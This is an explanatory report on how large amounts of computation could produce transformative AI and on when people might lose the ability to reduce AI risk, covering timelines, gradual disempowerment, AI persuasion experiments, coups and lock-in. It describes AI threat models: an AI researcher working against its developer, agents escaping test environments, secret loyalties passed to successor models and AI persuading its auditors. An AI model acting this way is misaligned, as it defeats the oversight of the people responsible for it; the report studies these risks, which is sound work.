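# High-compute routes to transformative AI and the AI-induced point of no return

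## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Transformative AI is AI that causes a change comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters disagree about how far off it is, and much of the disagreement is about computation. Some think the methods developers already use would be enough if run with far more computation. Others think those methods lack something important, or that the necessary computation will remain unavailable for decades. A high-compute route to transformative AI is a particular way of using a very large amount of computation to create it, such as enlarging a language model or simulating evolution.

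AI could leave people unable to change course well before anything like a takeover is visible. If so, the deadline for reducing the risks comes before the transformation itself.

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the function does its job well. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes modern AI as mostly a matter of harnessing one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things out and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this stage with teaching the models of Anthropic and other companies to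 solve science problems and write code. Both techniques were in use before 2020, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) attributes progress since then mainly to scale.

In one sense, more computation would certainly be enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who now forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, points out in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021) that theorems show neural networks can approximate practically any function, and that a long enough search over designs would find the right one. But that search might need more computation than anyone will ever have, so the dispute is meaningful only once someone sets a limit. Kokotajlo set it at 10^35 FLOP.

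### Counting computation

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that beat professional players of the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. A machine doing a million billion operations a second would take a little over three years to perform 10^23 FLOP and about three trillion years to perform 10^35.

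Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the twelve orders of magnitude between AlphaStar and Kokotajlo's limit are a factor of a trillion.

Training compute is the total number of FLOP that a developer uses to train one model. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3, released in 2020, with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks these figures, is Grok 4's, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This is about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3, or a little over three orders of magnitude more. Developers often don't publish these figures, so larger runs may well exist.

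Training compute alone understates progress, because developers also learn to get more out of each operation. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms since a fixed earlier year. Suppose a model is trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, using methods that need a tenth as much compute as those of 2020 to get the same result. Its effective compute in 2020 terms is 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Since Kokotajlo's limit assumes the ideas of 2020, developers can approach it both by buying more chips and by improving their methods.

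Forecasters now build models around effective compute. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), for example, estimates how much would be needed for an automated coder, meaning AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The measure doesn't work if a new method does something the old one could not have done at any scale, because the improvement can't then be expressed as an equivalent amount of compute.

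### Short and long timelines

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. It is best expressed as a probability distribution, because a single year leaves out most of what the forecaster believes. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord illustrates this with Kokotajlo's forecast, as it stood earlier in 2026, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo saw only a 27% chance of reaching the milestone by then. The median was 2030, and he saw a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years.

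People with short timelines expect the milestone within a few years. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. That April, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had.

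A long-timeline forecaster is someone who thinks the milestone is still far off, which now means a median date at least a decade away. Ord gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a spring 2026 survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers about a similar milestone, AI that outperforms a strong professional at nearly all the desk work in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists and, if so, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave 2047. The typical panel member therefore has a long timeline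 too, and Erdil seems sceptical only when compared with people such as Amodei.

The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have also changed. Ord, citing an essay by the policy researcher Helen Toner, writes that before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, "short" could mean ten to twenty years, and "long" meant seeing no sign that human-level AI would arrive within thirty. Many people with long timelines now say ten or twenty years. In 2020, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus put artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, fifty years away. By February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median was 2033, although it had moved two years later over the preceding twelve months.

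Forecasters may expect transformative AI to take a long time because they think it needs an enormous amount of computation, or because they think the requirement is modest but expect budgets to grow slowly and chips and algorithms to improve slowly. Kokotajlo's thought experiment challenges only beliefs about how much computation is needed.

### A trillion times more computation

Kokotajlo published it in March 2021. In the story, a "Compute Fairy" visits Earth in 2016 and makes every computer a trillion times faster, with memory and data transfer to match. Researchers then have five years to use the machines. The teams that built AlphaStar and GPT-3 with about 10^23 FLOP each now have 10^35 FLOP per project. An ordinary academic experiment goes from 10^20 FLOP to 10^32, and students' laptops speed up by the same factor. The five years give experts time to practise at smaller sizes first,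 so the scenario is more generous than one in which they scale up GPT-3 once without any trial runs.

Kokotajlo then asked readers what people could build and how likely transformative AI was to appear by the end of 2020. Readers were to ignore side effects, such as the chance that miraculous computers would make everyone more careful about safety. The fairy story is a way to estimate the probability that 10^35 FLOP or less would be enough to train a transformative model with the ideas of 2020. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra had recently built an influential timelines model around that probability. Kokotajlo found that disagreements about it could move the model's dates by about a decade, while most other disagreements with the model made little difference.

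In answer to the first question Kokotajlo sketched five research programmes:

- OmegaStar is a game-playing agent with a network the size of a human brain, which learns thousands of computer games and a good deal else besides.
- Amp(GPT-7) is a vastly enlarged successor to GPT-3, with many calls to the model organised into something like a bureaucracy that divides up large tasks.
- Crystal Nights is a rerun of evolution in a planet-sized virtual world, under conditions that favour intelligence.
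- Skunkworks is automated engineering, in which software generates designs, tests them in very detailed simulations and keeps the best.
- Neuromorph is a simulated brain that starts from a rough scan of a real one, with a search over the missing details until it behaves intelligently.

Kokotajlo expected each of the five programmes to produce something transformative, and ended by challenging people with long timelines to explain why they "wouldn't be transformative (or more generally, wouldn't cause an AI-induced PONR)". An AI-induced PONR, or point of no return, is the time after which, because of AI, people who want to reduce its risks have lost most of their power to do so.

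The challenge favours the person making it, because one working programme is enough to establish the conclusion and a sceptic therefore has to find fault with all five. But the programmes' chances of success are correlated. If larger networks stopped improving for some general reason, OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) would probably both fail.

A reviewer on LessWrong, where the post appeared, thought Kokotajlo had put the burden of proof in the wrong place. The reviewer praised the question of what a fixed amount of computation could do, because it exposes better or less compute-intensive options that people miss when they start from one imagined technology and ask how much computation it would need. But the reviewer objected that the five answers describe the inputs and leave the reader to assume impressive results. The Skunkworks answer, for example, is only that engineers would run much bigger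 simulations, with no account of what they could then make.

This is a fair criticism, and Kokotajlo conceded part of it. The post left out supporting arguments, such as the evidence that networks improve predictably with size, partly to save space and partly because he was uneasy about publishing designs for powerful AI. That unease is also why he chose such a large increase in compute. He wrote that six extra orders of magnitude would have made much the same point, but three would have been too few. Training compute has since grown by about three orders of magnitude, not counting better algorithms, so the argument is no longer purely hypothetical.

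### The route missing from the list

Kokotajlo did not list AI that does AI research, the route that now dominates the debate. A system on this route has to design, run and interpret experiments well enough to speed up the development of its successor, which is then better at the same work. It need not transform anything directly. If AI progress keeps accelerating because AI does the research, forecasters call the result an intelligence explosion. The computation goes into training the AI researcher and running many copies of it and their experiments.

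This route changes the original question because the initial AI researcher might come from known methods and more computation, but its successors would use whatever methods it discovered. Someone who is certain that the ideas of 2020 could never produce transformative AI, even with 10^35 FLOP, could therefore still expect it soon.

AI companies are openly trying to automate AI research. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to do so. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) calls the end point recursive self-improvement, meaning an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic had not reached that point. Its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025, though code volume is only a rough measure of the pace of research.

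More direct evidence came in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, had unusually deep access to the company. It estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

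The estimate still led forecasters to shorten their timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human AI researchers working without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Cotra (2026) reviews the same evidence in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and finds that a naive extrapolation, with the acceleration compounding, gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra's 2020 model had put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050.

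The route also matters for control, because the research would happen inside a few companies. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI has only modest effects on the world until a breakthrough sets off very rapid progress. People could then pass a point of no return while ordinary life looked much as before. Forethought thinks this path gets too much attention, because present systems already seem close to changing the economy and how people make decisions. Kaplan, writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, nevertheless treats recursive self-improvement without human oversight as something developers must avoid.

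### The order of the assessment

Two people who disagree about whether a system would be transformative, or would cause a point of no return, may have different events in mind. Forecasting the point of no return therefore first requires a usable test for it. The next step is to estimate how much computation transformative AI might need and how much developers have or will soon have.

The report then describes what the computation would achieve on each route. It starts with teams of language models, which are closest to what companies already sell, and then covers agents that learn by trial and error in many environments, simulated evolution, simulated brains, engineering by large-scale simulation, and other narrow systems. AI that does AI research comes last because any of the other routes might supply the AI researcher. The report then weighs the routes that still look plausible against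 the best reasons for expecting a long wait, including the possibility that one obstacle blocks several routes at once. It makes sense to attach probabilities and dates only after considering those reasons.

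## Deciding what would count as a point of no return

A system need not be transformative to cause a point of no return. A persuasion tool or a fleet of security robots might be enough.

Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) defines the point of no return as "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". Kokotajlo thought it might come years before superhuman AI is deployed, or before world output doubles within four years, two milestones that forecasters often use.

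The definition came out of conversations about careers. If AI takeover is near, a plan that requires many years of preparation is a poor choice, because the person may be ready too late to help. But takeover ordinarily means that AI has firm political control of the world, and people could lose their last chance to prevent takeover long before it happens. Suppose a student starts a five-year doctorate in 2027, the last chance to prevent takeover passes in 2031, and AI takes control in 2036. The student would finish four years before the takeover, but a year too late to help prevent it.

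In one of the two endings of the scenario *AI 2027*, a company finds evidence that its AI researcher, Agent-4, is working against it, and a committee votes to keep using the system anyway. The AI wipes out humanity more than two years later, but the vote is a better candidate for the point of no return.

Ord had made a similar argument about existential risks, which are risks to humanity's whole long-term potential. In *#72 – Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, he said that people should focus on "the time of action", when they can still do something, rather than the time of the event. If an asteroid were on course for Earth, for example, the date to focus on would be the last one for launching a mission to deflect it or for starting to stockpile enough food. By Ord's definition, an existential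 catastrophe happens when humanity loses its potential, even if nobody dies until later.

Kokotajlo's point of no return is close to Ord's catastrophe, but it is a loss of power by a particular group of people rather than a loss for humanity. Afterwards that group can no longer control the outcome, which might still be good because the AI might turn out to be harmless or someone else might deal with it. A forecaster who expects a point of no return therefore still has to estimate how likely a disaster is.

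Kokotajlo later distinguished AI-induced points of no return from those that a nuclear war or a pandemic might cause. Someone deciding whether to go to graduate school should consider both kinds, but a forecast about AI concerns only those that AI causes.

### Influence as a curve

One way to make the definition precise is to treat influence as a quantity that changes over time:

influence at time *t* = (risk of disaster if nobody makes any further effort after *t*) − (risk of disaster if people do the best they realistically can after *t*)

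Suppose the risk is 30% if nobody does anything more and 20% if everyone concerned about it does their best. Their influence is then ten percentage points. The point of no return is the time after which their influence stays below some chosen fraction of today's level. If that fraction is a tenth, they reach it when their best efforts can never again reduce the risk by as much as one percentage point.

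The word "stays" matters because influence can rise as well as fall. For example, a frightening accident might persuade governments to act, or a researcher might find a better safety technique. Influence also falls to nothing when the danger has passed, because no risk is left to reduce. That outcome is a success, so a point of no return also requires that the risk is still substantial.

Critics object that no such point exists. One of them gave the example of a falling one-kilogram ball, which gains 9.8 metres per second of speed every second. A net can stop the ball only while the ball's momentum is below the net's limit. A net with a limit of 49 kilogram-metres per second works for the first five seconds, and one twice as strong works for ten. It makes no sense to ask when it becomes too late to stop the ball without specifying the net, and the answer can't help anyone decide how strong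 a net to buy, because it depends on the net.

The same critic doubted that people would ever lose their influence over something as complicated as AI at an identifiable moment, and thought they lost a little of it with each missed opportunity. A pessimist might say they had already lost most of it, some when OpenAI was founded and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on the problem.

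Kokotajlo accepted much of this. He replied that the point of no return is relative to a group and what it can do, and that he measured the loss against the influence people have now, regardless of how much they had before. By that definition, the point cannot already have passed. His original post had also allowed that control might be lost gradually over several years, and that this might already have begun. The critic objected that the post treated this possibility as an afterthought, when gradual loss is the real situation and a single date at best approximates it.

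A threshold on the curve is still useful for making decisions, even though the critic is right about the concept. Suppose influence halves every five years, so that it falls to a tenth of today's level after about seventeen. A funder choosing between a two-year project and an eight-year project doesn't need to know whether the "real" point of no return is at a half or a tenth. About 76% of today's influence will remain when the shorter project delivers and about 33% when the longer one does, so the longer project has to be roughly 2.3 times as valuable to be worth choosing. If influence halves every three months instead, it falls to a tenth after ten months, and both projects will finish too late.

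The choice of threshold therefore matters a great deal if influence declines slowly, but little if it collapses quickly. In the slow case, a forecaster should give dates for at least two thresholds. The kind of plan matters too. Ord has argued that some work to reduce existential risk is most valuable early, while other work is more valuable later. For example, setting a field's direction and helping it grow take time to produce results, but people can target their efforts better when a danger is close enough to see clearly.

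Governments face a similar problem. California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both require developers to assess the risk of losing control of their systems, but officials have no agreed test for when control is lost. They could raise the alarm over a minor failure, or miss a serious loss of control because nothing dramatic had happened. It helps to have specific examples of what could push influence below the threshold. Kokotajlo gave three, and later work on coups and on permanent institutions adds two more.

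### Dangerous AI that nobody can align

In Kokotajlo's first example, one developer has a superhuman agent that is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, that is, make its goals match what people intend. Other developers will soon build and release their own, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger. Only another such agent would be powerful enough to oppose an unaligned superhuman agent. The AI might then take years to gain control, but people could no longer prevent it.

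Whether the point of no return has passed depends on three lengths of time: how far ahead the leading developer is, how long it would take to solve the alignment problem, and how long it would take to get every serious competitor to stop. If the lead is shorter than both of the others, the leader achieves nothing lasting by holding back. For example, if the lead is six months, alignment would take two years and negotiations would take eighteen months, the leader can only choose who releases the dangerous system first. If the lead were two and a half years, the leader would have time for either solution.

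*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reports that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. These models are reportedly far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, and others want training to stop. Both companies have also disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments.

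The Axios report supports part of the condition, since two rivals appear to have dangerous systems at about the same time and neither has a long lead. But a model can be unsafe to release today without being impossible to align, and the staff disagree about whether the problem is fixable. "Many employees" could also mean anything from a vocal minority to most of the research staff. The companies also haven't committed to going ahead. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

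If this condition were approaching, outsiders would see delayed releases, growing use of models that only company staff can reach, and public appeals for rivals or governments to slow down. All of these have other explanations, including a shortage of chips. A stronger sign would be a company that asked for a halt, failed to get one, and then resumed training because a competitor had not stopped.

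A breakthrough in alignment or an enforceable agreement to stop would restore people's influence. Kokotajlo still thinks an agreement is worth pursuing. Lawfare interviewed him about *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for delaying superintelligence. He and his co-authors think the delay is necessary for the benefits of highly capable AI to outweigh the disruption. There would be little reason to write such a proposal if the point of no return had already passed. How long the opportunity lasts is critical, because an agreement among a few companies that each need enormous computing centres is much easier to enforce than one reached after the methods have spread and become cheap.

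### AI too profitable to restrain

In Kokotajlo's second example, which doesn't require a superhuman agent, many weak or narrow AI systems become part of the economy and start to speed up growth. Their capabilities improve much faster than the techniques for making them safe. They earn so much money that any attempt to slow them down, or to keep them out of positions of power, meets overwhelming political opposition. People then wish they had built a movement earlier, when the opposition was weaker.

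Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop a more far-reaching version in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people can steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need human workers, thinkers and soldiers, so they cannot neglect people too badly and still function. If AI replaces people in these roles, the institutions will no longer depend on them, and people will also find it harder to steer the institutions deliberately.

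Most households rely on wages to buy things. Kulveit and colleagues note that wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of US output for over a century, and that consumer spending accounts for about 70%. If AI does most of the work, workers no longer receive most of the income, so they have less to spend and firms have less reason to make what workers want. Competition pushes each firm to hand work to AI even if its managers dislike the result, because close human oversight makes a firm slower and more expensive than its rivals. Young people may also stop learning skills they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines harder to do without.

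States depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and willing compliance. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives off AI profits with a rentier state, which lives off oil or a similar source of income and so has less need to answer to its people. The obvious remedy for lost wages is for the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then get most of their money from a government that no longer relied on them for its own, and they would have to rely on its continued goodwill.

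Culture has a similar safeguard. Ideas that badly harm the people who hold them tend to die out with those people, which has limited how destructive an ideology can be. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this limit would weaken if AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves. Their early example is Sydney, the volatile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users wrote about Sydney, their writing entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text could then prompt other companies' models into similar behaviour. The harm was small, but the behaviour spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

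Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people are comfortable and perhaps richer than ever but direct a shrinking share of what happens, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get food, land or energy. Under Kokotajlo's definition, the point of no return can come before either, as soon as people who want to restrain AI can no longer win the political argument. That could happen while most workers still have jobs.

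This makes the condition hard to detect in advance. In a simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the early years of automation and collapse only shortly before machines can do everything. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence of safety. Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching labour's share of output, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how much popular culture people still create. A more direct test of political entrenchment would be whether governments can still impose a costly restriction on AI after an accident and keep it in force when companies complain.

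Users have already resisted the loss of an AI system on a small scale. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, people who had grown attached to the older model protested, and the company quickly restored it for paying customers. But OpenAI eventually withdrew it, and attachment to a chatbot is a much weaker obstacle to withdrawing AI than a hospital system's or an army's inability to operate without it.

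A participant in the LessWrong discussion *ai timelines and points of no return* objected to the idea of a "soft" point of no return, at which people could still turn AI off in theory but there is no longer enough geopolitical will to do it. Political will fluctuates, the participant wrote, so its absence at one moment does not show that there is no going back. For this reason, an unfavourable government or a lost vote should not be enough to count as a point of no return. Entrenchment becomes one only when the institutions that could revive political will, such as parties, courts and the press, have themselves come to depend on AI or on the companies that sell it.

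The gradual accounts have another weakness. They assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out in a critique of two of them, including Kulveit and colleagues'. But mass unemployment or a failing welfare system might lead to strikes, sabotage or a change of government, any of which could interrupt that progress. Forethought also considers the opposite possibility, that a fast-growing economy would make society richer, more familiar with AI and more willing to spend money on safety, so that influence would rise for a time before it fell.

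Kulveit and colleagues' most useful reply is that the institutions people might turn to for help are under pressure too. People might hope to use the state to protect workers, but companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying the state and shaping public opinion. This requires no conspiracy by AI systems, since the tobacco industry did much the same for decades. The argument shows that checks and balances could fail together, but not that they will, and Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how quickly people would lose influence. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. If they are right that it would happen, it is better to act before the dependence forms than to try to undo it afterwards.

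### Persuasion that wrecks shared reasoning

In Kokotajlo's third example, AI is not very capable except at persuasion. Politics becomes so tribal, and powerful factions have such good tools for holding attention, that nobody can get governments or AI companies to take the risks seriously. People who work on AI safety might also become worse at judging what is true. This could happen on a route that never produced transformative AI. Experimenters have gathered more evidence on this condition than on any of the others.

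Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how persuasive AI has become. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change with the change after a non-political chat. Ordinary people recruited online shifted opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. The AI systems shifted opinions by about 13 points.

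The researchers coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This did not make them significantly more persuasive, and the AI kept its advantage. That advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to a debater's message length and writing speed. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. People's sense of having been lied to was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was false.

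The AI also had an advantage in raising money when participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. It raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity raised it by about 7 pence. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found, in experiments with 19,145 people, that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

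But the changes mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders still had a detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months. The participants had also agreed to a conversation lasting a median of fourteen minutes, which a real campaign would struggle to arrange.

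Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied AI persuasion in conversations that nobody had arranged. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave people four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

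Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved it by about half a point, or 0.36 standard deviations. When the answers were treated as votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, quiet persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which could easily have been chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21.

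The quiet version was weak partly because the chatbot seldom had an opportunity to make its argument. The researchers had picked basic income because it connects with everyday conversations about jobs and money, and later added an economics news story and suggested topics to encourage such conversations. Even so, 40% of the group never encountered the argument. Among those who did, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Passing mentions also gave people much less exposure than a debate, with sentences naming basic income totaling a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. People rated the modified chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

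The tenfold difference between the two kinds of persuasion probably overstates the lasting advantage of open conversation. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, when it was strongest. If it faded as much as the effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, about 0.05 standard deviations would remain after some months, close to the quiet version's effect. This calculation is rough because the two studies used different topics and countries, but together they suggest that current chatbots have small lasting effects on political opinion with either method.

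This is evidence against the idea that persuasive chatbots have already ruined public debate, or that a company could do so by secretly changing a few lines of instructions. It is weaker evidence about Kokotajlo's condition, which concerns reasoning "in the relevant places". A few hundred people run the leading AI companies and the government bodies that oversee them. If they consult AI all day about policy, they won't be protected, as the participants in the American study were, by a shortage of openings for AI to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the related danger that an AI with bad goals could persuade the people who audit it. Neither study tested officials or company executives, or what happens when several factions in a society use these tools against one another for years.

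One sign of real damage would be that well-informed people stopped changing their minds when the evidence changed, or that groups using different AI assistants could no longer agree on what had happened in an accident. A large shift in the polls would be weaker evidence, because opinions also shift for good reasons.

Covert persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers, which makes it easier to detect. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could regularly put the same questions to chatbots and look for politicised changes. Forethought points out that AI could also improve public reasoning by helping people forecast, check claims and reach agreements. If audits and better tools arrive before people become dependent on biased ones, this condition looks reversible for longer than the others. It gets harder to reverse once the people who would commission the audits rely on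 the audited systems for their view of the problem.

### A small group that seizes power

Someone could use obedient AI to take control of a state. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that nobody has ever seized or held a country alone. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials administer decisions and workers keep services running, and any of them can refuse. AI that can do these jobs removes the need for their cooperation.

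Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could give a small group its opportunity. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person instead of to the law. Someone at an AI company might build a secret loyalty into its models, which would behave normally while other institutions came to rely on them. If those models then helped design their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. A group might also have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, weapons research or political strategy, giving it the equivalent of a huge, secret expert staff.

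Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that human security forces restrain a government because leaders cannot harm the population too much without antagonising the soldiers and police who come from it, and because individuals can disobey an order they find monstrous. AI surveillance would also make protests easier to find and stop before they grew. A government with automated forces would have less to fear from both its army and its people.

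No one has carried out a coup of this kind, so the evidence is indirect. The history of failed coups supports the claim that human cooperation matters. Axios reported that there are internal models far stronger than the public ones, which makes exclusive access more than a theoretical possibility. Nobody has shown that present systems could replace an army or run a ministry without a great deal of human help. The condition requires AI that is reliable as well as clever, because a single bad decision can ruin a plot that depends on thousands of automated ones.

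The capability required may still fall well short of transformative AI. A small state with a weak army might be vulnerable before a large one, but controlling it would probably not take away most of the world's influence over AI. To do that, the group would need to control a leading AI company or a major power, or have a decisive advantage over both.

The warning signs are likely to be administrative decisions, such as a military buying AI systems that follow only one office's orders, a company exempting its executives from the restrictions that apply to other users, or a government removing the inspectors who could examine a model for secret loyalties. Davidson and his co-authors instead recommend clear rules that AI must not help anyone seize power illegitimately, audits for secret loyalties, and access to the strongest systems for several bodies that can check one another.

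Before automation is complete, people can undo a coup as they have in the past, by striking, defecting or refusing orders. Once the new rulers control automated security forces and the AI that maintains them, the main hope of undoing it is a rival state or a split among the rulers. The point of no return would therefore probably come when people handed over the systems that could defeat resistance, which might be months or years before anyone used them.

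### Institutions or values made permanent

A seizure of power may not last, because rulers die, their successors want different things, and empires lose wars. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) concludes that artificial general intelligence could remove these causes of change and make an institution stable for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

Their argument covers the reasons institutions change. One is that a constitution's meaning depends on its readers, who interpret it differently. AI could preserve a much fuller record of what the founders wanted, perhaps including digital minds that later generations could consult about doubtful cases. Computers can also store information almost perfectly by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ. For example, suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of damage before the next check, and the computer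 uses the majority version. The chance of an error is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and about 1 in 100,000 with five. Adding copies and checking more often can make that chance as low as anyone wants.

An institution could run on copies of AI systems that, unlike human officials, don't grow old or change their minds. It could test each new system against the old ones before trusting it. If the institution were dominant, or if all the major powers had agreed to establish it, it might face no outside rival strong enough to overthrow it. It could also spread its computers widely enough to survive natural disasters.

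Ord had a similar worry that did not depend on AI. In *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord* (2018), he counted permanent totalitarianism among the existential risks, along with extinction and the collapse of civilisation. He doubted that the Nazis could have sustained a thousand-year Reich with the technology of the time, but thought better surveillance and genetic engineering might make lasting tyranny possible. AI adds a way to preserve the rulers' goals after they are gone.

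Lock-in of this kind needs AI that faithfully pursues the goals its founders give it. Solving the alignment problem would therefore remove the danger of an unaligned AI taking control, but make such lock-in more feasible. If the problem isn't solved, an unaligned AI that gained control could still use the same methods to preserve its own goals permanently.

The case for lock-in is almost entirely theoretical. It shows that known causes of institutional change have possible technical remedies, but not that anyone will apply all of them successfully. Software has faults that its designers did not foresee, and copying the software preserves them. A system that has to interpret its founders' wishes in circumstances they never imagined might also drift while following its instructions exactly. These objections are stronger against lock-in lasting trillions of years than against lock-in lasting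 a few centuries, which would be long enough for a point of no return.

A lasting arrangement can be good even if it limits people's future options, as a permanent ban on AI-enabled coups would, because it can also reduce the risk. An arrangement is worrying if it leaves the risk high, or serves only some people's values, and also prevents anyone from correcting the mistake. The founding documents and the design of the enforcement system would contain signs of this. For example, a rule might have no amendment procedure, or the AI that enforces it might also control who may modify that AI. Fixed expiry dates, a requirement for renewed consent and several independent centres of power would all help keep the arrangement reversible. People have to include these safeguards at the start, because an institution built to resist change will also resist adding them later.

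### A checklist for any route

Anyone assessing whether a route could cause a point of no return can ask:

- Whose influence would fall, and which of their plans would stop working?
- Which of the five conditions could the route bring about: unalignable AI with rivals close behind, entrenchment, ruined reasoning, a seizure of power or lock-in? Which parts of that condition would still be missing?
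- How capable would the AI have to be, and is that below the level needed to transform the world?
- What would people outside the company or government see beforehand, and what innocent explanation would fit the same signs?
- What could restore the lost influence, and could people do it before the opportunity closed?
- Would influence stay below a tenth of today's level while the risk remained high, or would it probably recover?

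## Estimating the computation needed and the computation available

Cotra's 2020 model is still the usual starting point for estimating how much computation transformative AI would take. Cotra built it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know whether such AI could plausibly arrive within ten to twenty years. The model first estimates how many FLOP a developer would need to train transformative AI with 2020 methods, and then when someone could afford that much computation.

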